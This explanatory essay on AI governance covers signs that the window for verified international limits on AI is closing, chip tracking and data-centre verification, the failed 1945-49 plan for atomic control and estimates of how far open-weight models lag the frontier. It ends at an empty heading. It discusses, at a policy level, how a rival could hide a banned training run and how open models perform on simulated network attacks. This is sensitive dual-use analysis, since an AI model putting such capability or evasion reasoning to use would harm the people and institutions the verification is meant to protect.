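# Signs that the window for AI coordination is closing

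## What a coordination window is and what would close it

In AI governance, the coordination window is the period in which the main AI actors could still agree on limits to the technology, and check that everyone keeps to them, if they wanted to. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether governments will still be able to limit AI development if they later decide they must, and lists ways in which they could lose that option. The answer can change from year to year because a limit depends on facts such as where the chips are, who holds the strongest models and whether the US and Chinese governments are talking. Some of these facts are observable. A sign is a quantity or event that people propose as evidence that the window is narrowing.

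Many governments and researchers do not want such limits at all, and they have reasons. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes about as strict a regime as anyone has drafted. It lists the regime's drawbacks: lost benefits from better AI, some openings for authoritarian power, the end of the American lead, secrets leaked through inspections, and losses for industry and financial markets. It also acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may impose rules that do nothing or do harm, while those who wait for proof may leave people exposed. A government more worried about acting too early may still want to know whether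 waiting will take away its chance to act later.

So asking whether the option survives does not presuppose using it. Keeping it open does require some sacrifice, which Barnett thinks is small. He recommends keeping chip production concentrated in few countries and steering small buyers towards renting computing power instead of owning chips. A country that hopes to build its own chip industry would probably not consider that a small sacrifice. Barnett and Scher both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers argue for a halt. Much of the detailed thinking about verification comes from the institute, but a reader can check the technical parts without sharing its view of the danger.

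### Three levels of coordination

At the lowest level, governments share information about where the large data centres are, how capable the newest systems are and what has gone wrong with them. The next level is agreed safety rules, such as common tests before a company releases a model. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), written mostly by Chinese institutions with foreign experts, stays at these two levels. It calls for comparable safety evaluations, checks on whether developers keep their safety commitments, and joint handling of incidents, but leaves out military AI. The highest level is a verified cap on the size of training runs, or a full pause, with inspection good enough that each side would stake its security on it.

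Even the lower levels are mostly not in place. The World Internet Conference found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it reviewed had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

The window can close for one level of coordination while staying open for another. If AI chips are spread across thousands of unrecorded sites, nobody can verify a cap, but governments can still warn each other about a dangerous model. A war between the United States and China would close the window for all three levels at once, including the easiest, even if every chip stayed where it was.

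The boundary between safety rules and a verified cap is not sharp. Barnett points out that slowing or steering AI development takes largely the same machinery as halting it, if the parties want high assurance. Rules that rely on legal liability or companies' own reports need much less of it. The levels therefore differ mainly in how much proof each party demands from the others, and two rivals in a race will demand a lot.

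### Models, chips and the arithmetic of training

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date, so today's frontier models will later be ordinary even if their capabilities don't change. A model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone who has the weights can run and modify the model. Most leading American developers keep their weights private and sell access to their models over the internet. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Bengio and colleagues stress that a developer cannot recall such a model after release and that users can remove its safeguards more easily.

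Compute means the chips and computing work that go into training or running AI. The work is measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and training runs are compared by their total FLOP. The European Union's AI Act, for example, uses 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that may pose "systemic risks", as the research group Epoch AI notes. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) gives the example of Google's TPUv7, which performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion uses only rated speed and ignores memory and networking, which can differ a good deal between two fleets with the same figure.

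These units make it possible to work out what a training run needs. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* puts the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second, so a single chip running flat out would need about 160 years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. Real training runs get less than the paper speed. If they get half:

| Size of training run | Chips (H100) | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 1,000 | about four months |
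| 10²⁵ FLOP | 10,000 | about 12 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 100,000 | about four months |

An Epoch AI researcher quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives a higher figure for the 10²⁷ run, at least 200,000 chips. Developers usually put that many chips in one place or a few, since the chips must exchange data constantly during training. The largest data centre held about 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 and about 760,000 in late May 2026, and Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled every seven months.

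### Why training is easier to police than inference

Inference means running a finished model, and one copy needs very little hardware. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters and one of the strongest open-weight models at the time. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a release note from the team behind a popular program for running models, the easiest way to run it is on eight Nvidia B300 chips. Those chips make up a single server, and the model barely fits on it.

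*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how AI facilities of different sizes would look to an inspector or a satellite. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and has large water-cooled chillers, which are unusual for a building of its size. At 1,000, the cooling equipment resembles that of hospitals and supermarkets. At 100, the whole facility fits inside a 12-metre shipping container with no noticeable external cooling. The paper cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 100 kilowatts. Policing frontier training means monitoring the sites above 10 megawatts, but policing every copy of a model like Kimi K3 would mean monitoring far more than 30,000 sites, including single servers that draw well under 100 kilowatts.

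This contrast has limits. A company that serves millions of users also needs enormous fleets of chips for inference, so only small numbers of copies can run undetected. And training is easier to detect only when the run is large. A thousand H100s can reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about four months, and a cluster of that size is hard to spot from above.

Inference matters more with AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks and take actions with little human direction. Barnett argues that if agents become good enough at AI research, they could drive rapid improvement in AI methods through inference alone, with no large training run to detect. Deleting such a model would not solve the problem either, because no known method lets one state prove to another that it has destroyed every copy. Proposals for a verified limit are therefore nearly always designed to take effect before the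 training run.

### What a verified limit would require

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses "verification" to mean any process that gives one party more confidence that another is following the rules, usually by detecting violations. A verified cap on training has four minimum requirements.

**Known chips.** New chips are easier to track than existing ones because their supply chain has chokepoints. These are steps with so few suppliers that governments can use them to restrict or track chips. Koopmanschap and Barten name the main ones. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the advanced packaging that AI chips need. Only ASML builds the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside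 the processor. Inspectors at a few dozen sites could in principle count every new AI chip.

Chips already sold are harder to trace. Of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Chinese owners hold about 1.1 million, and the rest belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Epoch AI has traced far fewer chips to a specific building, and the large facilities it has catalogued individually house only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think further research could trace much of the remainder but would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for, which is a rough ceiling on the size of the largest hidden cluster. These figures come from public sources, and intelligence agencies presumably know more.

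**Monitored data centres.** Once the chips are in known buildings, inspectors have to check what they are used for. They can count the chips, install cameras, and rerun a sample of the declared work on trusted machines to compare results. Scher and Thiergart particularly favour a cruder method, throttling the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128, for example, would keep fast internal links but have only a slow connection to the outside, with enough capacity for a model's answers but too little for the traffic of a large training run. They judged in 2024 that most of their methods needed years of development, but that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. As a last resort, one side could switch its chips off and let the rival's inspectors confirm it, which requires almost no technology. That would sacrifice every useful service the chips provide, so better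 monitoring mainly helps by letting more of those services continue under a limit.

Coordination needs a rule that still limits dangerous AI. Nobody can measure danger directly, so proposals cap training FLOP instead. Scher and colleagues, for example, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Such a cap works only while models trained below it stay harmless. Better training methods weaken it, and so does distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation spreads existing capabilities cheaply, although it cannot by itself push the frontier forward. An agreement could therefore fail even if it tracked every chip and all parties complied.

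**Parties willing to be inspected.** Koopmanschap and Barten consider only whether inspection is technically feasible, noting that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may block it before technical ones do. They may well be right. Chips in military data centres are the obvious obstacle, since a state that refuses access may be hiding a training run or may just be protecting military secrets. The START treaties offer a precedent, as the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspection of nuclear sites despite deep mistrust. Barnett nonetheless thinks today's leaders are unlikely to accept the AI equivalent unless they come to see it as the only way out of a race to catastrophe.

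### From requirements to signs

If those are the requirements, a sign matters to the extent that it shows one of them failing. Each of the six possible signs below includes something that people can now count or date.

| Sign | Requirement it threatens | Something observable |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap copies of frontier capability | Monitored data centres | Months by which the best open-weight model trails the frontier (its lag) |
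| Weaker control over chips | Known chips | Output of new suppliers; chips without a traced owner |
| Working AI agents | A rule that still binds | Length and kind of task that agents finish unaided |
| Economic dependence | Willing parties | Spending and services that a limit would interrupt |
| Hardening rivalry | Willing parties | Talks held, cancelled or replaced by new controls |
| A growing number of actors | Willing parties, known chips | Countries and companies near the frontier |

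This sorting is rough. Agents, for instance, also make a limit more disruptive once businesses rely on them, and some people worry that competition will favour the agents that are hardest to control. The last three signs are also a different sort of evidence from the first three. The location of a chip is a physical fact, whereas a government that rejects inspection one year may ask for it the next, after a bad enough accident.

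Four questions apply to every sign. What exactly does someone measure? Which way is it moving? What reading would matter? Can anyone reverse it?

Chips without a traced owner show why all four are necessary. A measurement exists, though it relies on public records and estimates. The untraced share can fall while the untraced total rises, so the direction depends on which is used, and the total is what matters for a hidden training run. How many missing chips would matter depends on the agreement's cap on training compute. Under a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, a cheat would need to gather and hide around 100,000 H100s to finish a prohibited run within four months, but under a cap of 10²⁵, around 1,000 would be enough. An agreement with a high cap could therefore tolerate a number of missing chips that would defeat one with a low cap. Reversal would mean finding the chips again, which Barnett rates as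 difficult. He rates a state's refusal of inspection as reversible and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model's weights as almost impossible to reverse.

The third question, at what value an agreement stops working, is most often left unanswered when a sign is proposed. It is easy to show that a number is rising and much harder to find that value, but without it we can't use the trend to estimate when the window will close.

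## International control of atomic energy, 1945–1949

The Americans who tried to put the atomic bomb under international control after 1945 believed there was a threshold of this kind. While only the United States had the bomb, it could offer to give up its monopoly as part of a deal. That offer would no longer be possible once the Soviet Union had a bomb too. Forecasters predicted when the monopoly would end, and the Soviet test of 29 August 1949 showed how wrong most of them were. Part of the Soviet record has since become public, so historians can also examine whether the two governments could have agreed at all.

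### A plan designed to give early warning

In November 1945 President Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada committed to seeking international control of atomic energy. They cited the bomb's destructive power, the lack of any defence against it, and the impossibility of a lasting monopoly. In December Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on the subject. To prepare the American position, a State Department committee under Dean Acheson appointed five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, who ran a public electricity authority. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, wartime head of the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, taught the others the science and did much of the drafting. In March 1946 *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) set out what historians now call the Acheson–Lilienthal plan.

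The consultants unanimously gave up the obvious scheme they had started from, which was to outlaw the bomb and send inspectors to check. Much of the process of making nuclear material is the same for power stations and bombs, so inspectors would have to establish a government's intentions as well as its activities. One uranium-separation plant under national control would need an estimated 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as meters. Barnard and colleagues doubted that good scientists would take a job that consisted of looking for bad faith. Without good scientists, the agency would fall behind the technology and end up searching for factories "of whose principle of design and operation one has never heard". Each country would also suspect its rivals of cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat first.

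The consultants proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. This would make violations much easier for inspectors to identify. If only the authority may mine uranium, any national mine is a violation, whatever its owner says the ore is for. The consultants called the mere opening of such a mine a "red light", and they wanted such signals to come early enough for other countries to act. In current terms, they wanted a long response window, meaning the time a party has to answer a breakout (a secret advance by one side while the others comply) before it becomes decisive. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would be far ahead if the arrangement collapsed.

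The plan rested on two technical claims. The first was that nobody could make a bomb without uranium, which gave the authority a specific material to control. The second was that engineers could "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in another isotope, so that it could be used for power but not for explosives. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the episode for people thinking about technologies such as AI, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) consider the second claim a plausibly foreseeable mistake. Other scientists attacked it within weeks. The consultants had admitted that a country could remove the denaturant with enough effort, but they still relied on denaturing to separate safe work from dangerous work.

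In the passage that Atomic Archive reproduces, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* says that the American atomic monopoly "will inevitably disappear" and that international control would only hasten its end. The report leaves open when the United States would stop making bombs.

### The dispute over who goes first

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an elderly financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal, and gave him the power to change it. The revised version Baruch presented on 14 June 1946 left uranium mining and refining to private industry. Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack, and the great powers would lose their veto in atomic matters. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), the United States would get rid of its bombs once the authority could ensure that no other state could build one.

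Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed nearly the reverse. Governments would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of a treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay. One UN committee would organise the exchange of scientific information, and another would make sure countries kept to the agreement.

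Most of the public argument was about the veto, which probably mattered little. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond as they liked, including by going to war, whatever happened in the Security Council. Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and the commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, all made this point at the time.

The order of the steps was a harder problem. Baruch's plan began with a survey of Soviet resources, before the Americans gave up anything comparable. The survey could identify targets for American bombers, and the United States could withdraw once it had the results. Wallace compared this to a card game in which the Soviets held only two cards, their uranium and their scientific progress, and had to show both before the Americans decided whether to go on playing. Gromyko's sequence was just as lopsided, since the United States would have destroyed its whole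 arsenal in three months in return for other countries' promises.

Smaller steps might have narrowed the gap between the two sides. In November 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime science, proposed starting with free exchange of basic research, then phasing in inspection, and finally converting the bombs to peaceful uses. The Soviets would still have had to open their facilities to inspection while the American bombs existed. Zaidi and Dafoe think better drafting would not have solved the problem, because any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked to Moscow like a threat to its survival.

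At the end of December 1946, the UN commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The abstentions were enough to block the plan because it still had to pass the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Debate continued into 1948, but OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office, says the plan was a dead letter by early 1947.

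### How long would the monopoly last?

American officials and scientists had been forecasting the Soviet bomb since before the first American one exploded. Their main estimates, as historians have collected them, look like this beside the real date:

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | First Soviet bomb | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vannevar Bush and James Conant, science administrators | September 1944 | possible within four years | about 1 year too early |
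| General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project | from November 1945 | usually "twenty years" | about 16 years too late |
| CIA estimates office | October 1946 | 1950–1953 | 4 months to 4 years too late |
| British Joint Intelligence Committee | July 1948 | by January 1951 | about 16 months too late |
| CIA | July 1948 | most probably mid-1953 | nearly 4 years too late |
| CIA | 24 August 1949 | most probably mid-1953 | nearly 4 years too late |

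The last of these came out five days before the test. Burr (2009), who edited the declassified documents, found that on 20 September 1949, three weeks after the explosion, CIA analysts again gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. By then an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska had collected radioactive dust on its filters, and other parts of the government were working out where it had come from. Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September.

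The most accurate forecasts came from Bush and Conant, and from the Manhattan Project scientists who warned in 1944 and 1945 that the Soviets would need only a few years. They argued that the basic physics was known worldwide and that there was no single "atomic secret" to guard. Groves predicted a long American monopoly, arguing that the Soviets were backward and lacked ore. His view prevailed, largely because people assumed that the man with the most secrets had the best information. Zaidi and Dafoe trace Truman's belief in a long monopoly directly to Groves. Secrecy rules made it hard for Bush, Conant and the physicist Leo Szilard to contest the point, and Groves treated one of his main reasons, the buying-up of uranium, as a state secret. As a result, hardly anyone could check the forecast that mattered most. Truman may have been even more confident than Groves; according to War on the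 Rocks, he thought the Soviets would "never" match the American achievement.

The closeness of the scientists' forecast does not show that they could predict the future. "Within four years" described what another country could do if it tried, and there were so many forecasts that some were bound to be close. People also overestimated Soviet progress. In one survey in October 1947, about 60% of Americans thought the Soviet Union was already making atomic bombs in quantity.

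The CIA's record is more useful because the same office kept revising the same estimate. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) shows that the estimate became more precise but less accurate, as the expected date of the first Soviet bomb narrowed from 1950–1953 towards 1953. In *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), a memorandum to Truman, the CIA's director admitted that his analysts could not determine how far the Soviets had got and were projecting from American, British and Canadian experience. This assumed that the Soviets would need about as long as the United States had, even though they already knew that a bomb would work. At the time, the agency thought the United States probably had five years left before the first Soviet bomb, but it had less than fourteen months.

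### The uranium chokepoint

Like chips today, uranium was a physical input that seemed scarce enough to control. In 1944 the United States and Britain set up the Combined Development Trust to buy it up around the world. The Nuclear Museum records that the Trust obtained exclusive rights to the output of the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo, and that Brazil and the Netherlands agreed to keep their supplies from the Soviet Union. Groves (1945) reported on 3 December that the Trust's group of nations controlled 97% of world uranium output.

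That figure may well have been correct, but it covered only the countries already producing. In the same letter Groves listed large deposits of poorer ore that could be developed soon, 60% of it in South Africa and 40% in Sweden. State Department minutes show that he also warned the committee hearing the letter of a worldwide trend towards nationalising uranium. The monopoly's weak points were therefore on record from the start. Even a high share of current output doesn't show whether a government willing to pay any price could mine enough poor ore at home for its first few bombs.

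The Soviet Union used low-grade ore, which often contained 1 or 2% uranium, while American high-grade ore contained 50% or more. Groves believed that exploiting low-grade ore quickly would take a "revolution in extraction techniques". Steury agrees that the shortage was a real handicap, so the effort to corner the market probably delayed the Soviet program somewhat. But by 1946 the Soviets were mining usable deposits in the Urals that Western analysts had no direct evidence of.

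Analysts did have very good indirect evidence of Soviet uranium production. In December 1946 a chemical engineer at a plant near Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that it had begun making distilled calcium, which was so pure that its only plausible use at that scale was to produce uranium metal. By January the plant was shipping 30 tons a month, while the entire United States made 3 to 5 tons of calcium a year. The engineer later supplied shipping papers for rail cars bound for a known Soviet uranium works, and wartime aerial photographs of the plant matched the production figures. Analysts calculated from the amount of calcium that the Soviets could be making up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month.

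In June 1947 analysts compared evidence of a large Soviet atomic programme with their estimate of Soviet ore reserves, which came from pre-war geological surveys. The two conflicted, and the analysts trusted the surveys. They reasoned that a programme of that size was impossible with so little ore, so it must be going badly. Their belief that a shortage of ore would hold the Soviets back led them to dismiss the best evidence that it was not doing so. A year later the CIA conceded that its reserve estimates had been too low. It raised its forecast of how many bombs the Soviets might build but kept 1953 as the most probable date of the first one.

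### What nobody was counting

Some of the most important facts were missing from every estimate. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, and his scientists had reports from spies inside the Manhattan Project, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs. Burr thinks these reports saved them a year or two. Steury notes that CIA analysts still believed until at least 1950 that the Soviets had gained nothing from this espionage. A saving of a year or two does not fully explain the error in the 1953 forecast.

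The United States gave the Soviet Union some help openly. A few days after Hiroshima, it published the Smyth Report, an official account of its atomic bomb project, with Groves's approval. The Soviet secret police had the report translated and printed in 30,000 copies. The first edition mentioned an unexpected problem at the Hanford reactors. Groves had the passage cut from the second edition, so Soviet readers who compared the two could see what he wanted to hide.

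American officials misjudged their own side as well. In January 1946 military planners drew up a war plan that called for 196 atomic bombs, but at the end of that year the United States had about seven. Truman did not learn the number until 1947, and it shocked him. When diplomats weighed the monopoly's value in negotiation, hardly any of them could have said how many bombs the country had.

These errors certainly made the lack of an agreement easier to accept, whether or not they prevented one. Baruch and his advisers preferred no deal to a worse deal because they believed the United States would stay dominant for decades. But better forecasts might have made war more likely. Several American generals wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it could arm, and even the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening war. Zaidi and Dafoe think that overconfidence helped keep such ideas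 in check, and that solid intelligence on Soviet progress could have rallied support for a preventive war.

### Was there ever an open window?

This argument assumes that an agreement was possible, which Zaidi and Dafoe doubt. They call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each sufficient. American officials wanted the bomb to offset the Soviet army in Europe. Stalin wanted his own bomb and no foreign inspectors. Relations had been worsening since early 1945, and the exposure of a Soviet spy ring in February 1946 weakened the remaining American support for international control. By mid-1946, they argue, the Truman administration was negotiating only for propaganda. They think success would have required something as drastic as Stalin's death in 1945 or far less conflict over Europe, and that clearer thinking and better procedure would not have been enough.

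The historian David Holloway comes to a similar view from the Soviet side. His *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, published by the Wilson Center, examines the cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, in late 1946. Some look encouraging. On 7 November Molotov suggested adding permanent international control, with special inspection bodies, to the Soviet proposal, and Stalin approved two days later. In December a General Assembly committee unanimously adopted a disarmament resolution that included most of Molotov's wording. An observer in New York that month could reasonably have seen both as signs of an opening.

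Molotov's reason for the change was that the Americans were scoring points because the Soviet proposal did not mention control. The inspection bodies would also have operated within the Security Council system, where Moscow had a veto. Holloway concludes that Stalin and Molotov took the talks seriously but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. He quotes Gromyko, who judged forty years later that Stalin would never have given up building his own bomb.

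Critics blame American choices instead. Wallace thought in 1946 that no government in the Soviet position would accept Baruch's sequence. The historian Shane Maddock, as reported by Zaidi and Dafoe, goes further and holds that Baruch designed the plan as an "obvious propaganda ploy". The critics are right about the terms, since an American government that badly wanted a treaty would not have opened with a survey of Soviet resources and a quarrel over the veto. But they lack evidence that Stalin would have let inspectors in on any terms. The cables are the closest to such evidence that anyone has found.

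The pessimists' evidence also has gaps. Gromyko was recalling events from four decades earlier. The crash programme shows that Stalin wanted a bomb, but governments sometimes build weapons in order to trade them away. Historians have also had far more American sources than Soviet ones. Still, the pessimists have the better case for 1946 itself.

If there was a window for international control, it was probably open between 1944 and the bombing of Hiroshima, when the public did not know about the bomb and only a small circle could have watched for signs that the window was closing. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the project and start negotiating before anyone had a bomb. Churchill thought Bohr was close to committing a crime by discussing atomic matters with Soviet citizens. At Potsdam in July 1945, Truman avoided telling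 Stalin clearly what the United States had. After Hiroshima, Stalin committed fully to catching up. No one can know whether he would have responded to an earlier approach.

### What governments agreed on later

*The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (Galilei, 2026) dates the closing of the window for a central atomic authority to the Soviet test. Negotiations had already failed more than two years earlier, so there was no agreement in prospect for the test to prevent. The test is a natural date to choose because it ended the US monopoly, as people had been expecting.

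Countries still reached other kinds of nuclear agreements after the attempt at international control failed. The International Atomic Energy Agency, much weaker than the authority proposed in 1946, began work in 1957. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect the others' explosions from outside their territory. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let five countries keep their nuclear weapons, while the other members promised not to acquire any and to let the agency inspect their civilian nuclear work. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limits on their missiles in 1972 and later to inspections on each other's soil.

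None of these treaties required a nuclear power to give up its last bomb, which is a large part of why they were possible. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also relies on roughly the kind of inspection that Barnard and colleagues thought hopeless. It has done better than they would have predicted, although four countries outside it now have nuclear weapons. Countries that missed the chance of abolition in 1946 could still get a test ban seventeen years later, but in between they lived through an arms race in which the world's stock of bombs grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

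### How far the comparison with AI goes

*Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, takes the missile agreements of the 1970s as proof that bitter rivals can cooperate. Zaidi and Dafoe are warier of the analogy between nuclear weapons and AI. Governments owned the early nuclear industry, whereas private companies build most AI and will probably continue regardless of what governments do. AI is already in wide commercial use, and new developers face fewer barriers. Nuclear tests are also much easier to detect from outside. Extra warheads add little once a country has enough survivable ones, and nobody has identified a similar plateau for AI.

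The errors of judgement from this period apply to AI better than the technology does. Forecasters today can also assume that a follower will need as long as the leader did, or mistake a high share of the best product for control over the minimum a rival needs.

The two cases differ most in how much work remains after a theft. The Soviet Union had an informant inside Los Alamos and still needed four years of mining, reactor-building and plant construction before it could test a bomb. Someone who steals a finished AI model's weights needs only enough chips to run the model.

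## How far open-weight models trail the frontier

Developers of open-weight models put the weights online themselves, so nobody has to steal them. Since the start of 2025, three Chinese companies have published many of the strongest open-weight models. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and V4-Pro in April 2026. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K3 a year later and K3.1 Pro in autumn 2026. Z.ai, whose GLM series began at Tsinghua University in 2021, released GLM-5 in February 2026, GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 in August. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* attributes Z.ai's results mainly to the company's long experience with the series.

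By some measures, open-weight models have caught up. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, against 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The Kimi model also beat GPT-6 Astra on a composite index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). But that same week, GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's index, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Such rankings depend heavily on the choice of test, and they don't show how long a trailing model needs to catch up. Researchers estimate that lag by converting scores into time.

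### Measuring a lag with a clock

The simplest way to measure the lag uses a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that many models attempt. The researcher sets score thresholds, say every five percentage points, and records when the first closed model and the first open model cross each one. The time between those two dates is one measurement of the lag.

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024, and it crossed several benchmark thresholds. DeepSeek R1 crossed several of the same thresholds on 20 January 2025, 130 days (4.3 months) later.

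That 4.3-month gap can be assigned to either date. A backward-looking measure assigns it to January 2025, when R1's release put the best open model where the closed frontier had been 4.3 months earlier. A forward-looking measure assigns it to September 2024 and gives the time open developers needed to match a closed model that was new then. A government would usually find the forward-looking measure more useful, since it wants to plan for the day when today's best capabilities become downloadable. But nobody can calculate that measure for today's best models, because open models haven't matched them yet. Averaging only the gaps that have already closed would leave out the slowest cases and make recent gaps look too short.

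Published estimates are therefore mostly backward-looking, and a jump at the frontier does not affect them until an open model matches it.

The measured lag can also be wrong in smaller ways. The first model to cross a threshold may have had a lucky run, and this is more likely to happen with a closed model because many benchmarks include more closed models than open ones. The measured lag is also too long if nobody tested the best open model available at the time. And because it is counted from a model's release, it leaves out any stronger models that companies have not released.

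### Estimates from three months to ten

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* compares the leading open and closed models on an index that combines many benchmarks. It also includes an estimate from a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), covers hacking, software, science and mathematics. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's separate index for hacking. The newest figures come from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which counts the days that open models took to reach earlier frontier scores. A 2026 analysis applied the clock method to 17 benchmarks and about 110 threshold crossings.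 The questions in eight of those benchmarks are not public.

| Estimate | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index, average | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| 17 benchmarks, 2026 | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| 17 benchmarks, 2026 | Private tests | 8–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hacking | 4–7 months |
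| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, all fields | about 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | about 4 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly | about 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon's Ergo | 177 days |

AISI's range of four to seven months comes from two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, some easy enough for a data analyst and some requiring more than ten years' experience in security. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model released five months before it.

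The second was a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which AISI calls "The Last Ones". It has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, as far as step 11 and then stalled. It got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the hacking frontier even when it was new, so DeepSeek's lag on this test was longer than the seven months at the top of AISI's range. AISI gives the simulated attacks less weight because it has only a few of them, and because a model that stalls may be struggling with long tasks in general rather than lacking hacking skill.

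The open models were cheaper. At advertised prices, a full attempt at the network cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, which partly makes up for its being a weaker model when only one attempt needs to succeed.

It is unclear whether hacking ability spreads faster than other abilities, because the estimates disagree. CAISI matched GLM-5.2 to a February model in hacking but to a December one overall, so the lag in hacking was shorter. Epoch AI estimated a longer lag in hacking, at six to seven months compared with four overall. The two groups used different tests and partly different sets of models.

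A more important difference is between public and private tests, with the measured lag almost twice as long on private ones. The obvious explanation is that developers train on public questions, either on purpose or because they fail to filter them out of the training data. Results for GLM-5.2 fit this explanation. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing software bugs, it scored 75% against 81% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in a different programming language, it scored 42% against GPT-5.5's 78%. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

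Hosting problems could also explain some of the difference in the 17-benchmark analysis. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse than it should. This doesn't explain CAISI's result, because CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and first checked that it could reproduce Z.ai's published scores. Contamination can also favour closed models. OpenAI has had access to FrontierMath, one of the private tests, which may make the lag look longer than it is. Even so, the private tests are probably the better guide to work that doesn't resemble any published benchmark.

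### Why the gap seems both to close and to widen

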